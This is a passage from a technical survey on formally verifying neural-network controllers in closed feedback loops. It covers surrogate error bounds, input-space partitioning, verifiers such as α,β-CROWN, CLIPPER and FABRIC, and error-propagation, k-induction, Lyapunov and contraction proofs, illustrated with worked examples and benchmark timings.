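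This would probably not have helped in the Lorenz test. The small network was trained from scratch, so its neurons do not correspond to particular neurons in the large one. Padding the narrower network with zeros makes the formula apply, but W − W′ is then about as large as the weights themselves. An engineer who expects to need a certificate might therefore do better to prune the large network than to train a new, smaller one.

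Worst-case bounds can become very wide by the output layer, even for closely related networks. *SimCert* (2026) addresses this with a probabilistic certificate of similarity, which can be useful for compression but does not prove that the networks are close.

### Verifying one model through another

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, derive an error bound from the relationship between two models, so they do not have to search for the largest difference. A neural ODE is a differential equation ẋ = f(x) whose right-hand side is a network. The corresponding residual network, or ResNet, computes u + f(u) from an input u, which is one Euler step of length 1. By Taylor's theorem, the exact state at time 1 differs from the ResNet's output by

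½ f′(x(t*))·f(x(t*)),

where f′ is the Jacobian and t* is some unknown time between 0 and 1, possibly a different one for each coordinate. For example, take ẋ = −x/2 with u = 1. The ResNet gives 0.5 and the exact answer is about 0.607, so the error is 0.107. The formula becomes x/8, and x falls from 1 to 0.607 along the way, so the error must lie between 0.076 and 0.125.

For a whole set of inputs, Sayed and his co-authors first enclose every state the neural ODE passes through between times 0 and 1, then bound the formula over that enclosure. Adding the resulting box of errors to the ResNet's reachable set gives a set that contains all outputs of the neural ODE. Negating the box and adding it to the neural ODE's reachable set gives one that contains all outputs of the ResNet.

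Sayed and colleagues tested this on a neural ODE with five state variables. The largest error in any coordinate was at most 0.064. An earlier formula multiplies this figure by (e^L − 1)/L, where L is the system's Lipschitz constant. Here L is 3.62, so the factor is about 10 and the resulting bound is 0.64. They proved the safety property for both models with the smaller bound, but the proof failed with the larger one because the sets extended well outside the safe region.

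It is less clear whether the method saves computation, because the enclosure of all states up to time 1 already includes the neural ODE's final states, and a verifier could check their safety without using the ResNet. The error formula may be more widely useful. For an Euler step of length Δt it becomes (Δt²/2)·f′(x)·f(x), so an engineer who bounds this term can extend a proof about a discretized system to the continuous one at the sampling times.

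## Partitioning the input space to verify the closed loop

Once the surrogate has a proven error bound ε, the verifier can work out where the closed loop can go, which usually requires dividing X again. The new cells don't need to match the ones used to certify ε, because their purpose is to tighten the bounds on the controller and the model together.

### One cell and three cells

In the running example, ε is 1/32, or 0.03125. Suppose we want to prove with interval arithmetic that the loop never leaves X = [0, 1]. Over the whole of X, the surrogate's output lies in [0, 0.5], the control in [0, 0.25] and the disturbance in [−0.03125, 0.03125]. Adding these intervals gives a bound of [−0.031, 0.781] on the next state. The lower end is outside X, so the proof fails, although the real system's next state is always in [0.125, 0.5].

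The same arithmetic on three cells gives a better answer:

| Cell | N(x) | π(x) | Next state, with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.0625] | [0.125, 0.25] | [0.094, 0.344] |
| [0.25, 0.5] | [0.0625, 0.125] | [0, 0.125] | [0.031, 0.281] |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.125, 0.5] | 0 | [0.094, 0.531] |

The three results together cover [0.031, 0.531], which is inside X. Every state in X belongs to one of the cells, so the loop never leaves X.

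The failed proof added N = 0, which occurs only at x = 0, to π = 0, which occurs only when x ≥ 0.5. None of the three cells contains both x = 0 and a state with x ≥ 0.5. Partitioning therefore restores some of the link between controller and model that is lost when they are bounded separately. Cutting X only at 0.5 would not have been enough, because the cell [0, 0.5] contains both x = 0 and x = 0.5.

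On a cell of width h to the left of 0.5, the interval sum is too wide by 0.25h at each end, so halving the cell width halves the excess. Partitioning doesn't shrink the disturbance, though, so no partition can make the result narrower than [0.094, 0.531] with this ε. Linear relaxation of the controller and surrogate together reaches that interval with a single cell, so a verifier with tighter bounds needs fewer cells.

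Linear relaxations also improve on smaller boxes. For a product xy, which is common in equations of motion, Li and colleagues give the lower bound

xy ≥ ℓ_y·x + ℓ_x·y − ℓ_x·ℓ_y,

where ℓ_x and ℓ_y are the lower ends of the two ranges. The gap between the two sides is (x − ℓ_x)(y − ℓ_y), which is never more than the area of the box. Halving either side of the box halves the largest gap.

### Uniform grids

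*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest scheme. It divides the set of starting states into a regular grid, computes each cell's reachable sets over the whole time horizon, and takes their union across cells at each time step. The scheme works with any method for computing reachable sets.

On the double integrator from the opening section, 16 cells cut the error of the joint linear bounds to 34. Everett and colleagues also tried bounding the network with semidefinite programming, a more precise method that optimizes over matrices. Without cells, it had an error of 207 and took 43 seconds. The linear bounds with 16 cells were about six times tighter and took 0.26 seconds, so for this system partitioning was a much better use of time than the more precise method. Combining semidefinite programming with partitioning reduced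 the error to 12 but took 11 minutes.

The computing time is proportional to the number of cells: 0.017 seconds for one, 0.066 for four and 0.265 for 16. But the double integrator has only two state variables, so 16 cells give four intervals per axis. With six state variables, even one cut per axis produces 64 cells.

### Using simulations to choose the cuts

A uniform grid also splits cells whose bounds are already tight. In the running example, four equal cells give the same result as the three above, because the interval bound on [0.5, 1] is exact before the disturbance is added.

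Everett and colleagues adapt a method that uses simulations to find the loose cells. It runs the loop from randomly chosen starting states and draws a box around the simulated states at each time step. It then computes reachable sets for the whole starting set and repeats these steps:

1. Pick the cell whose reachable sets extend furthest beyond the simulated boxes.
2. If its sets lie inside the simulated boxes at every time step, leave the cell alone.
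3. Otherwise, cut it in half and compute reachable sets for both halves.

The result is the union of all the cells' sets. The simulations determine only where to split the input space, so a poor sample wastes time but can't make the result unsound.

For one step of the surrogate loop without the disturbance, the simulated box is [0.125, 0.5] if the samples include x = 0.5 and x = 1. The whole of X gives [0, 0.75], which extends beyond this box, so the method cuts X in half. The right half gives exactly [0.125, 0.5] and needs no further cuts. The left half gives [0, 0.375] and must be cut again. Each later cut produces a left piece that needs no further cuts and a right piece, next to 0.5, that does. After cuts at 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, the five cells give a lower bound of 0.109. A uniform grid needs 16 cells to reach the same bound.

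The cell next to 0.5 would never pass, however small, so the method needs a limit on time or on the number of cells. Everett and colleagues show that the computed sets fit the simulated states more tightly as the number of cells grows, but they don't compare the method's speed with that of a uniform grid.

### Cutting cells when their boxes start to grow

Both of these schemes cut only the starting set. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) also cuts cells partway through a trajectory, when the boxes begin to grow too fast. The paper identifies three causes of wide boxes: the loop stretches the distances between states, the cell started wide, or the bounds on the controller are loose.

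The algorithm works through the periods between controller updates one at a time. For each cell, it first computes the reachable box over a fraction of the period and uses the growth in the box's width to estimate the width at the end. For example, if a box widens by 10% in the first tenth of the period, exponential growth would make it about 2.6 times as wide by the end. If the estimate exceeds a limit set by the user, the algorithm returns to the start of the period and divides the cell.

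The algorithm also saves time by not analyzing the network again for every new cell. Linear bounds on the controller that hold on a cell also hold on every part of it, so smaller cells can reuse the bounds of the larger cell they came from. In the running example, the controller's upper line on X is 0.25 − 0.25x. Reusing it on [0.25, 0.5] gives an upper bound of 0.1875 on the control. This is tighter than the bound of 0.25 for the whole of X, though a fresh analysis of the small cell would give the exact maximum, 0.125. The user chooses how many levels of cells get a fresh analysis.

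Harapanahalli and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, their partitioning method produced reachable sets 33% more accurate than those of the best earlier algorithms, in a quarter of the time. The method works with nonlinear equations of motion and with any tool that computes interval bounds.

### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

The methods so far try to make the reachable sets tight everywhere. If the aim is to prove one particular property, a verifier can stop cutting a box as soon as the property holds there. α,β-CROWN does this in the last of its three stages. Li and colleagues write the property as F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, where F can combine the controller, the model and the safety requirement. The search then runs as follows:

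1. Put the whole box on a list.
2. Take a batch of boxes from the list and compute a linear lower bound on F for each.
3. Discard every box on which the lower bound is positive.
4. Cut each remaining box in two and put both halves on the list.
5. Stop when the list is empty, which proves the property, or when a search inside the boxes finds a counterexample.

In the running example, F could be the next state, since the state must not fall below 0. With interval bounds, the search rejects [0, 1], accepts [0.5, 1], rejects [0, 0.5] and accepts its two halves. It examines five boxes in total, and the three it accepts are the cells in the table. With linear bounds, it would accept [0, 1] immediately.

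With several variables, the verifier must choose which side of the box to cut. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer a rule that also uses the slopes of the linear bound. If the lower bound is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b, this rule cuts the side whose width times |aᵢ| is largest. Suppose the bound is 0.1x + 3y on a box 4 wide in x and 1 wide in y. The simplest rule would cut x, but the products are 0.4 for x and 3 for y, so the slope-based rule cuts y.

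This rule doesn't always help, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The score measures how strongly the bound depends on a variable, which may have little to do with how loose the bound is. For example, in a one-step check of a surrogate loop, the verifier treats the disturbance d as an input. The disturbance can have a high score, but splitting its range never tightens the bound because the loop simply adds d to the next state.

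Many properties apply only to part of the box. For example, to prove that the set where V(x) < ρ is invariant, the verifier has to show for every x in the box that either V(x) ≥ ρ, or the next state stays in the box and V decreases by the required amount. It can discard a sub-box as soon as one of these alternatives holds throughout it. It can therefore discard sub-boxes well outside the set while they are still large, and mainly has to search those inside the set or across its boundary.

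A graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The search stops after 360 seconds by default.

### Splitting on the state of a neuron

Instead of cutting the box, a verifier can consider a neuron's two states separately. The neuron needs no relaxation in either state.

In the running example, when x ≤ 0.5, the controller's neuron is active and the surrogate's ReLU(x − 0.5) is inactive, so the surrogate loop without disturbance is exactly 0.25 − 0.25x. However, a simple bounding procedure minimizes this expression over the whole box [0, 1] and gets 0, at x = 1. When x > 0.5, the loop is 0.75x − 0.25, and its minimum over the box is −0.25, at x = 0. Both minima occur at states that the case excludes, and both are worse lower bounds than the 0.125 that linear relaxation gives without any split.

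The remedy in α,β-CROWN is a method called β-CROWN, which *Closing the Loop* summarizes. It adds each condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. For the case x ≤ 0.5,

0.25 − 0.25x ≥ 0.25 − 0.25x + β(x − 0.5),

because the added term is never positive when x ≤ 0.5. Setting β = 0.25 cancels the x terms and leaves 0.125, the exact minimum. In the other case, subtracting β(x − 0.5) with β = 0.75 also gives 0.125. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can look for a good one by gradient steps, as it does for α.

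With one state variable, splitting on a neuron is the same as cutting the box at the neuron's kink, but with several, the neuron switches along a slanted plane that boxes can only roughly approximate. If k neurons can switch within the box, splitting on them gives at most 2^k cases regardless of the number of state variables, so the choice of neurons matters. α,β-CROWN ranks them by a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound, computes actual bounds for the top few, and splits on the best.

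### CLIPPER

*Closing the Loop* introduces CLIPPER, a verifier that can refine its bounds on the dynamics and split neurons in the same search. CLIPPER links all the time steps into one computation graph, so the bounds at a late step can still depend on the starting state.

CLIPPER encloses each nonlinear function in the equations of motion by computing lower and upper values on a grid of points. It then replaces these values with one linear function below and one above. For any slope a, the line

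ax + b, with b = the largest value of U(p) − a·p over the grid points p,

lies above the function, where U(p) is the upper value at p. For x²/2 with grid points 0, 0.5 and 1, the upper values are 0, 0.125 and 0.5. A slope of 0.5 gives the line 0.5x, which is up to 0.125 too high. If CLIPPER cuts the range at 0.5 and chooses a new slope for each half, it gets 0.25x on the left and 0.75x − 0.25 on the right. These are the two pieces of the surrogate N, and they are at most 0.03125 too high.

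At each stage of the search, CLIPPER can cut the range of a state variable or split a neuron. It scores each option by the gradient of the current bound and takes the one with the highest score. It can cut the state at any time step, whereas an ordinary verifier cuts only the starting set. For example, if CLIPPER cuts the speed range at step 15, it handles trajectories with a low speed at that step separately from those with a high speed, and recomputes the bounds for the later steps of each group.

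*Closing the Loop* measured the benefit of these later cuts on two benchmarks, using 96 cells in each run. Compared with cutting only the starting set, the later cuts made the final reachable set 1.4 times smaller for the unicycle (a simple car model) and 1.7 times smaller for attitude control. The runs took 15 to 25% longer.

The neuron splits have not yet shown a benefit. CLIPPER never used one on the competition benchmarks, where most of the looseness in the bounds came from the equations of motion. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven could switch during the first pass. Neuron splits may be more useful for larger controllers.

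*Closing the Loop* tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 tool competition. The closed loop violates the requirements in four of them, and for these CLIPPER only computed reachable sets. The table gives the time in seconds to prove the requirements in the other eight.

| Benchmark | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.5 | 12 | 60 | 10 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 0.7 | 562 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
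| Unicycle | 79 | 3,941 | 13 | inconclusive |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | not supported | inconclusive | 20 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 865 | not supported | 265 | inconclusive |
| Navigation, robust controller | 106 | not supported | 7.4 | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | inconclusive | not supported | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | inconclusive | not supported | inconclusive | inconclusive |

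OvertPoly encloses the dynamics on the same kind of grid but passes the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. CLIPPER was 24 to 800 times faster on the three instances that both could handle, which suggests that replacing the solver with fast linear bounds accounts for much of the improvement.

CORA was faster on the unicycle and on both navigation tasks. CLIPPER stores each reachable set as an axis-aligned box. When the vehicle turns, the set rotates and no longer fits such a box well, so CLIPPER needs more cells to compensate.

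The comparison with CORA is less reliable on the larger systems. All the tools here analyzed Euler-discretized versions of the benchmarks. In the competition, CORA worked from the differential equations and verified both the attitude control and quadrotor benchmarks. *Closing the Loop* attributes CORA's failure on attitude control to the sizes of the state and the network. But both were the same in the competition, so the discretization or the tool's settings probably contributed.

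These benchmarks come with formulas for the dynamics, so CLIPPER did not need a surrogate. But its model of the loop includes a bounded disturbance at every step, which could represent a surrogate's error.

### FABRIC

The enclosures in a forward analysis usually get looser with every step. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward part by working backwards from the unsafe set for the last few steps. For a loop of T steps, FABRIC computes F steps forwards and B steps backwards, with F + B = T.

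To prove that the loop avoids an unsafe set, FABRIC computes a backward set, which contains every state from which the loop might enter the unsafe set within B steps. The proof succeeds if the forward set at step F doesn't intersect the backward set and no earlier forward set intersects the unsafe set.

In the running example, suppose states below 0.13 are unsafe and the loop starts in [0.6, 0.7]. With the disturbance, the surrogate loop can enter the unsafe set in one step only from states between about 0.355 and 0.548 (the backward set). One forward step takes the starting set into [0.169, 0.306]. This interval contains no unsafe states and does not overlap the backward set, so the loop is safe for two steps.

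Proving that the loop reaches a goal requires a backward set that contains only states from which the loop is certain to reach the goal. The forward set at step F must lie entirely inside it. This backward set may omit some states that reach the goal, whereas the backward set for an unsafe set must include every state that could reach the unsafe set, even if it also includes some that cannot.

The backward sets are harder to compute because the earlier states aren't known in advance. The verifier has to enclose the dynamics over the whole operating range, which gives loose bounds. Akinwande and colleagues use the first result as a new, smaller range and repeat the calculation, stopping when the volume shrinks by less than about 1% or after ten rounds. On attitude control, this made the backward set about 200 times smaller than a single round did. For the goal, their best method samples states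 from the larger backward set, keeps those that lead to the goal, and fits a box among them. A forward analysis then confirms that the whole box leads there.

The table gives times in seconds for the largest controller they trained for each system.

| System | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
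| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

FABRIC was more than seven times faster for each property of the unicycle, even though only the last three of its 50 steps ran backwards. But FABRIC needs a separate run for each property, while one forward run checks both. For both properties together, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster on the unicycle but took twice as long on attitude control. On TORA, the backward analysis took far more time than it saved. Akinwande and colleagues chose the number of backward steps by hand, and choosing it automatically might improve these results.

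### How the number of cells grows

With 20 intervals per axis, a grid has 20² = 400 cells for two state variables and 20⁶ = 64 million for six. At the speed Everett and colleagues measured on the double integrator, 400 cells would take about seven seconds. Their quadrotor model has six state variables and took 0.11 seconds per cell, so 64 million cells would take 81 days.

Faster hardware delays the problem only slightly. A graphics card that processed a thousand cells in the time of one would reduce the 81 days to two hours, but two more state variables would raise the time to about a month. Even a two-dimensional grid can be slow if the networks are large. *Closing the Loop* cites an earlier analysis of a braking system with a camera-based controller. That analysis used a 100 × 100 grid, took 374 hours of computing on graphics cards, and left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells undecided.

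Cutting fewer axes helps more. In the unicycle's equations of motion, only the heading and the speed appear in nonlinear terms, so cutting the two position variables does not tighten the bounds on the dynamics. Dividing only heading and speed into 20 intervals each gives 400 cells, compared with 160,000 if all four variables are divided this way. The controller reads all four variables, so its bounds may still require some cuts in position. The slope-based rule in α,β-CROWN and the gradient scores in CLIPPER are meant to identify the useful axes automatically.

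Cutting only where the bounds fail also greatly reduces the number of cells, but less so when the bounds are loose in most of the region. Splitting on neurons avoids the growth in cells with the number of state variables, but the number of cases can double with every neuron that might switch. Tighter joint bounds are probably the most dependable way to delay the growth in cells, because they reduce the number of cuts needed along every axis.

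A system can have many state variables and need no partitioning. Everett and colleagues took about 25 seconds to compute reachable sets for a 270-variable model of part of the International Space Station, without dividing the starting set. The model's equations are linear, so only the controller needed a relaxation.

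## Carrying the error bound through time

A closeness proof bounds the surrogate's error over one step. Over many steps, these errors accumulate, and the control loop can shrink or amplify them. Whether a given ε is small enough therefore depends on the loop as well as the surrogate.

### How a one-step error grows

Suppose the true loop and the surrogate loop start from the same state, and the surrogate loop runs without disturbances. Let x_k and y_k be their states after k steps, and let e(k) be the distance between them. If G(x) = N(x) + π(x) is one step of the surrogate loop, then

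x_{k+1} − y_{k+1} = [f(x_k) − N(x_k)] + [G(x_k) − G(y_k)].

The first bracket is the surrogate's error at the true state, which is at most ε while x_k is in X. The second is at most L·e(k), where L is the Lipschitz constant of G. Together they give

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε.

Since e(0) = 0, the bound after k steps is ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^{k−1}), which equals ε(1 − L^k)/(1 − L) unless L = 1.

In the running example, the surrogate loop has slope −0.25 below 0.5 and 0.75 above it, so L = 0.75. The table shows the error bound for ε = 1/32 and three values of L.

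| Steps | L = 0.75 | L = 1 | L = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.156 | 0.256 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.313 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 10.7 |

With L = 0.75, the error stays within ε/(1 − L) = 0.125 however long the loop runs. With L = 1.25, the bound after ten steps is wider than X, so the prediction is useless.

L is a worst-case value, and the real error is often much smaller. After one step, both loops in the running example are in [0.125, 0.5], where the slope of G is −0.25. Using L = 0.25 from the second step onwards lowers the limit from 0.125 to 0.042. The actual gap between the loops settles at 0.023. *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion* (2026) derives a similar recursion for surrogates that predict probability distributions, and notes that L is usually above 1 for chaotic systems but is not the same as their long-run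 rate of error growth.

In continuous time, *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) proves the corresponding bound

e(t) ≤ (ε/L)(exp(Lt) − 1),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the learned rate of change. This bound always grows, because a Lipschitz constant does not distinguish between states that move apart and states that move together. For the surrogate ẏ = −y, L is 1, and with ε = 1/32 the bound reaches 688 after ten time units. The real error stays below 1/32 because all trajectories of this surrogate converge. A useful long-term bound in continuous time therefore needs a proof of contraction.

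### Model error and loose sets

The recursion describes a real difference between two systems. Reachable sets can also grow, even when ε is zero, because the verifier replaces each one with a larger, simpler shape. For example, if a system rotates the state by 45 degrees at every step, a square of starting states turns but keeps its size. If the verifier draws a new upright box around the set at each step, the sides of the box grow by a factor of √2 and are 32 times as long after ten steps.

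The running example has a milder version of this problem. Near the equilibrium, the surrogate loop multiplies the width of an interval by 0.25. Interval arithmetic bounds the surrogate and the controller separately, so it multiplies the width by 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. With a disturbance of up to 1/32 in either direction, the computed interval settles at a width of 0.25 instead of 0.083.

Partitioning and joint linear bounds tighten the sets, but only a more accurate surrogate or a more strongly contracting loop reduces the model error. Engineers can check which problem made a proof fail by repeating it with ε set to zero. If it still fails, a more accurate surrogate will not help.

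A proof can allow for the model error in three main ways. Inflating the reachable set at every step suits tasks of fixed, fairly short duration. An invariant set or k-induction suits loops that run indefinitely, because the proof covers only one or a few steps. A Lyapunov function, which decreases along trajectories, suits proofs that the system settles near a target.

### Inflating the reachable set

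Inflation computes the next set with the surrogate, then enlarges it by ε on every side. The table compares the resulting sets with the true reachable sets of the running example, starting from all of X.

| Step | True loop | Surrogate loop, inflated by 1/32 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.125, 0.5] | [0.094, 0.531] |
| 2 | [0.125, 0.195] | [0.094, 0.258] |
| 3 | [0.171, 0.195] | [0.154, 0.258] |
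| 4 | [0.171, 0.179] | [0.154, 0.243] |

An engineer could instead compute the surrogate's sets without disturbances and enlarge only the last one by e(4) = 0.085. With L = 0.75, this gives [0.110, 0.287], which is twice as wide as the set in the table. Enlarging the set at every step gives a narrower result here because the calculation uses the loop's actual slope at each set rather than the largest slope in X.

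The verifier must also check that each set lies inside X before using ε to compute the next one. Some methods calculate a new error bound for each set, and the set also depends on the bound. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* uses induction to show that this isn't circular. If the sets up to step k contain the true states, the error bounds calculated on them are valid, so the set at step k + 1 contains the true states too.

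If the verifier also linearizes the surrogate, it must add the linearization error at every step. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) notes that omitting this error makes the sets systematically too small. For example, on [0, 1], the tangent to x²/2 at x = 0.5 reaches at most 0.375, while the function reaches 0.5.

Uncertainty can also go inside the network. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) does this for a 16-neuron surrogate that predicts the pressure in a hydraulic unit. It adds bounded disturbances to the network's biases and its output, and makes them large enough for the reachable sets to contain every measured pressure. The sets are wider than those from a physics-based model, and the fit does not guarantee that they contain unmeasured pressures.

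### Fast reachable sets for learned dynamics

DiffReach (Shen and Chou, May 2026) represents the set of possible states as a linear function of the starting state plus an interval. Similar earlier tools usually reduce the set to a box before analyzing a network, which loses the link to the starting state. DiffReach's representation also stays the same size at every step, so a graphics card can process many sets at once.

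Shen and Chou tested DiffReach on 128 random starting sets over ten steps, using a network with three layers of 96 neurons. DiffReach was about 100 times faster than applying CROWN to all the steps together, and the sets it computed were slightly larger. They also tested ways to tighten the sets. Dividing the starting set into eight parts reduced the volume from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Twenty rounds of gradient-based refinement reduced the volume to 18.2 but took 108 milliseconds.

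The method also handled systems with many state variables. For six linked quadrotors with 72 variables in total, computing 100 steps took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those of sampled trajectories. The ranges were looser for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, where the computed range of the arm's tip was 1.8 to 2 times as wide as the sampled range. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced the ratio to about 1.5.

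Longer periods were harder, especially in continuous time. The next table gives the median ratio between the computed and sampled volumes for a single quadrotor.

| Length of the period | Learned discrete-time dynamics | Continuous-time loop | Continuous-time loop, eight parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Three times as long | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Five times as long | 1.9 | 18.6 | 6.2 |

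The continuous-time figures are too favorable because they leave out trajectories whose computed sets became infinitely large. These made up 42% of the trajectories without splitting and 24% with it.

Shen and Chou also trained networks with a penalty on the width of their reachable sets. This made the sets substantially tighter and the predictions only slightly less accurate. The penalty probably helps with model error too, since a network that spreads its inputs less tends to have a smaller L.

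In discrete time, adding ε to the interval I at every step would extend these sets from the learned dynamics to the real system, as long as they stay inside the region where ε holds. Shen and Chou did not test this, so it is unclear how much wider the sets would become.

### Invariant sets and k-induction

Inflation eventually fails if the sets keep growing. An invariance proof, like the three-cell one in the previous section, avoids this problem because it uses ε only once.

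Invariant sets may be hard to find for large systems. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) approximates, from inside and outside, the largest set in which some choice of action can always keep the state. The inner set is safe to use, and the outer one limits how much larger a safe set could be. The paper's models add a neural-network correction to a standard set of equations.

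A long task can also be divided into stages. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, study a small racing car on tracks made of five kinds of segment, such as straights and sharp turns. They prove that the car gets safely through each kind of segment from every state in an entry region to an exit region, and that every exit region leads into the entry region of whichever segment comes next. The looseness of the sets therefore builds up over only one segment, and the proof covers tracks of any length. They used known equations for the car, but the same argument would limit how long a surrogate's error could build up.

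k-induction is useful when a property always holds but one step is not enough to prove it. The proof has two parts:

1. From every permitted starting state, the property holds for the first k states.
2. Whenever the property holds for k states in a row, it also holds for the next one.

For k = 1, this is an ordinary proof of invariance. Suppose the running example starts in [0.15, 0.25] and the state must never exceed 0.26. The proof fails with k = 1 because the surrogate loop with its disturbance can go from 0 to 0.281. But the loop cannot reach 0 from any state in [0, 0.26], because one step from that interval leads to at least 0.153. The next step leads to at most 0.243. The first two states also meet the requirement, so the proof succeeds with k = 2.

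*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes whiRL 2.0, a tool that uses k-induction on controllers for computer networks. One of these controllers, Aurora, sets how fast to send data over the internet. Its inputs are three statistics about each of its last ten decisions, and it has a single hidden layer of 48 neurons. whiRL 2.0 needs no surrogate for the internet because it lets the new statistics take any values within given limits, much as a surrogate loop allows any disturbance up to ε. Consecutive inputs must contain the same statistics for the nine decisions they share.

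Amir and his co-authors proved that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if conditions stay excellent, and eventually lowers it if they stay poor. For such properties, the solver looks for k consecutive states in which the controller does not respond as required. If there are none, the controller must respond at least once in every k steps. The first property needed k = 2 and took a few seconds, while the second needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. Each extra step adds another copy of the network to the query, so k-induction is practical only when k is small. A counterexample may also start from a state the system never reaches, so whiRL 2.0 alternates these queries with a search for violations from permitted starting states.

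*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most 0 at the starting states and positive at the unsafe ones. In the usual version, B must never increase along a trajectory. Here B may rise by up to r in any one step, but after k steps it must be no higher than it was before them. B must exceed (k − 1)r at the unsafe states, so that a trajectory cannot reach them during a temporary rise.

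If an engineer checks these conditions on a surrogate without disturbances, the one-step condition needs a margin of L_B·ε and the k-step condition needs a margin of L_B·e(k), where L_B is the Lipschitz constant of B. The engineer therefore still needs the error recursion, but only over k steps.

### Lyapunov functions and the equilibrium

The true next state is within ε of the surrogate's prediction, so a Lyapunov function V can be up to L_V·ε higher at the true state than at the predicted one, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. The proof for the surrogate must therefore show that V falls by more than L_V·ε at every step.

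This margin can be very large. In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) train a Lyapunov function for robot arms and estimate L_V at up to about 600. Even with a model error of 0.01, V would have to fall at a rate of more than 6. They call their constants conservative, but 600 equals the first of the two terms in their formula for L_V, so the full bound may be higher. The estimate applies only to states within a distance of 3 from the origin, so the proof must also show that the system stays in that region.

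Close to the equilibrium, V is too small to fall by a fixed amount. In the running example, let V(x) = |x − 0.2|, the distance from the surrogate's equilibrium, so that L_V = 1. Below x = 0.5, the surrogate loop reduces this distance by three quarters at every step, so the condition becomes 0.75V > 1/32, which holds only when V is more than about 0.042. Above x = 0.5, the condition always holds.

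At x = 0.2, the true system moves to 0.17 and V rises from 0 to 0.03, so this is not just a weakness of the proof.

One can prove that the state approaches a small set around the equilibrium and stays near it. In the running example, this set is [0.158, 0.242]. A state inside it stays inside, because the next value of V is at most 0.25 × 0.042 + 0.031 = 0.042. Every trajectory from X also enters any slightly larger interval after finitely many steps.

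Li and colleagues give a general continuous-time version that uses two levels of V, c₁ < c₂. The verifier checks that V decreases wherever it lies between the two levels and that no trajectory leaves the surrounding box. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. With a surrogate, c₁ must be high enough for the margin to hold everywhere above it.

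*Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian* (2026) reaches a similar result for a controller built from learned models. It proves that the tracking error eventually stays within a bound that depends on the model error, but not that the tracking error goes to zero.

Using the slope of V at each state, instead of one L_V for the whole region, can make the final set much smaller. Suppose V = ‖x‖² in continuous time, V falls at a rate of at least V on the surrogate, the region has radius 3 and the model error is 0.01. The largest slope of V is 6, so with a constant margin V is guaranteed to decrease only where ‖x‖² > 0.06, which excludes a ball of radius 0.245. The slope at x is 2‖x‖, so a local margin requires only ‖x‖² > 0.02‖x‖ and excludes a ball of radius 0.02.

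### Proving contraction on cells

In a contracting loop, old errors fade. In continuous time, if the distance between trajectories of the surrogate loop shrinks at a rate of at least c, the error is at most

(ε/c)(1 − exp(−ct)),

which never exceeds ε/c. A loop that is not contracting in ordinary distance may be contracting in a weighted distance, where the weights form a matrix M(x) that can vary with the state. Engineers can train a network to find suitable weights.

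For a loop ẋ = g(x) with Jacobian J, the loop is contracting at rate c if the matrix

M·J + Jᵀ·M + Ṁ + 2c·M

has no positive eigenvalue at any state, where Ṁ is the rate of change of M along a trajectory. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, from December 2025, proves this one cell at a time. It first computes an interval for each entry of the matrix over the cell. It then builds a single matrix from the upper ends of the diagonal entries and the largest absolute values of the others. If this matrix has no positive eigenvalue, neither does the original one anywhere in the cell.

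For example, suppose both diagonal entries lie in [−3, −2] and both off-diagonal entries lie in [−1, 0.5]. The new matrix has −2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are −3 and −1, so the cell passes. A cell that fails can be cut in half along every axis, which gives 2ⁿ smaller cells for n state variables.

The paper tests the method on a pendulum with known equations. The controller has two layers of 16 neurons, and the network for M has two layers of 32. Training penalizes positive eigenvalues on a grid of 16 × 16 cells, and the region grows a little whenever all cells pass. After 20,000 rounds of training, the certified region covered angles up to about 160 degrees on either side of upright and speeds up to 5.33 radians per second.

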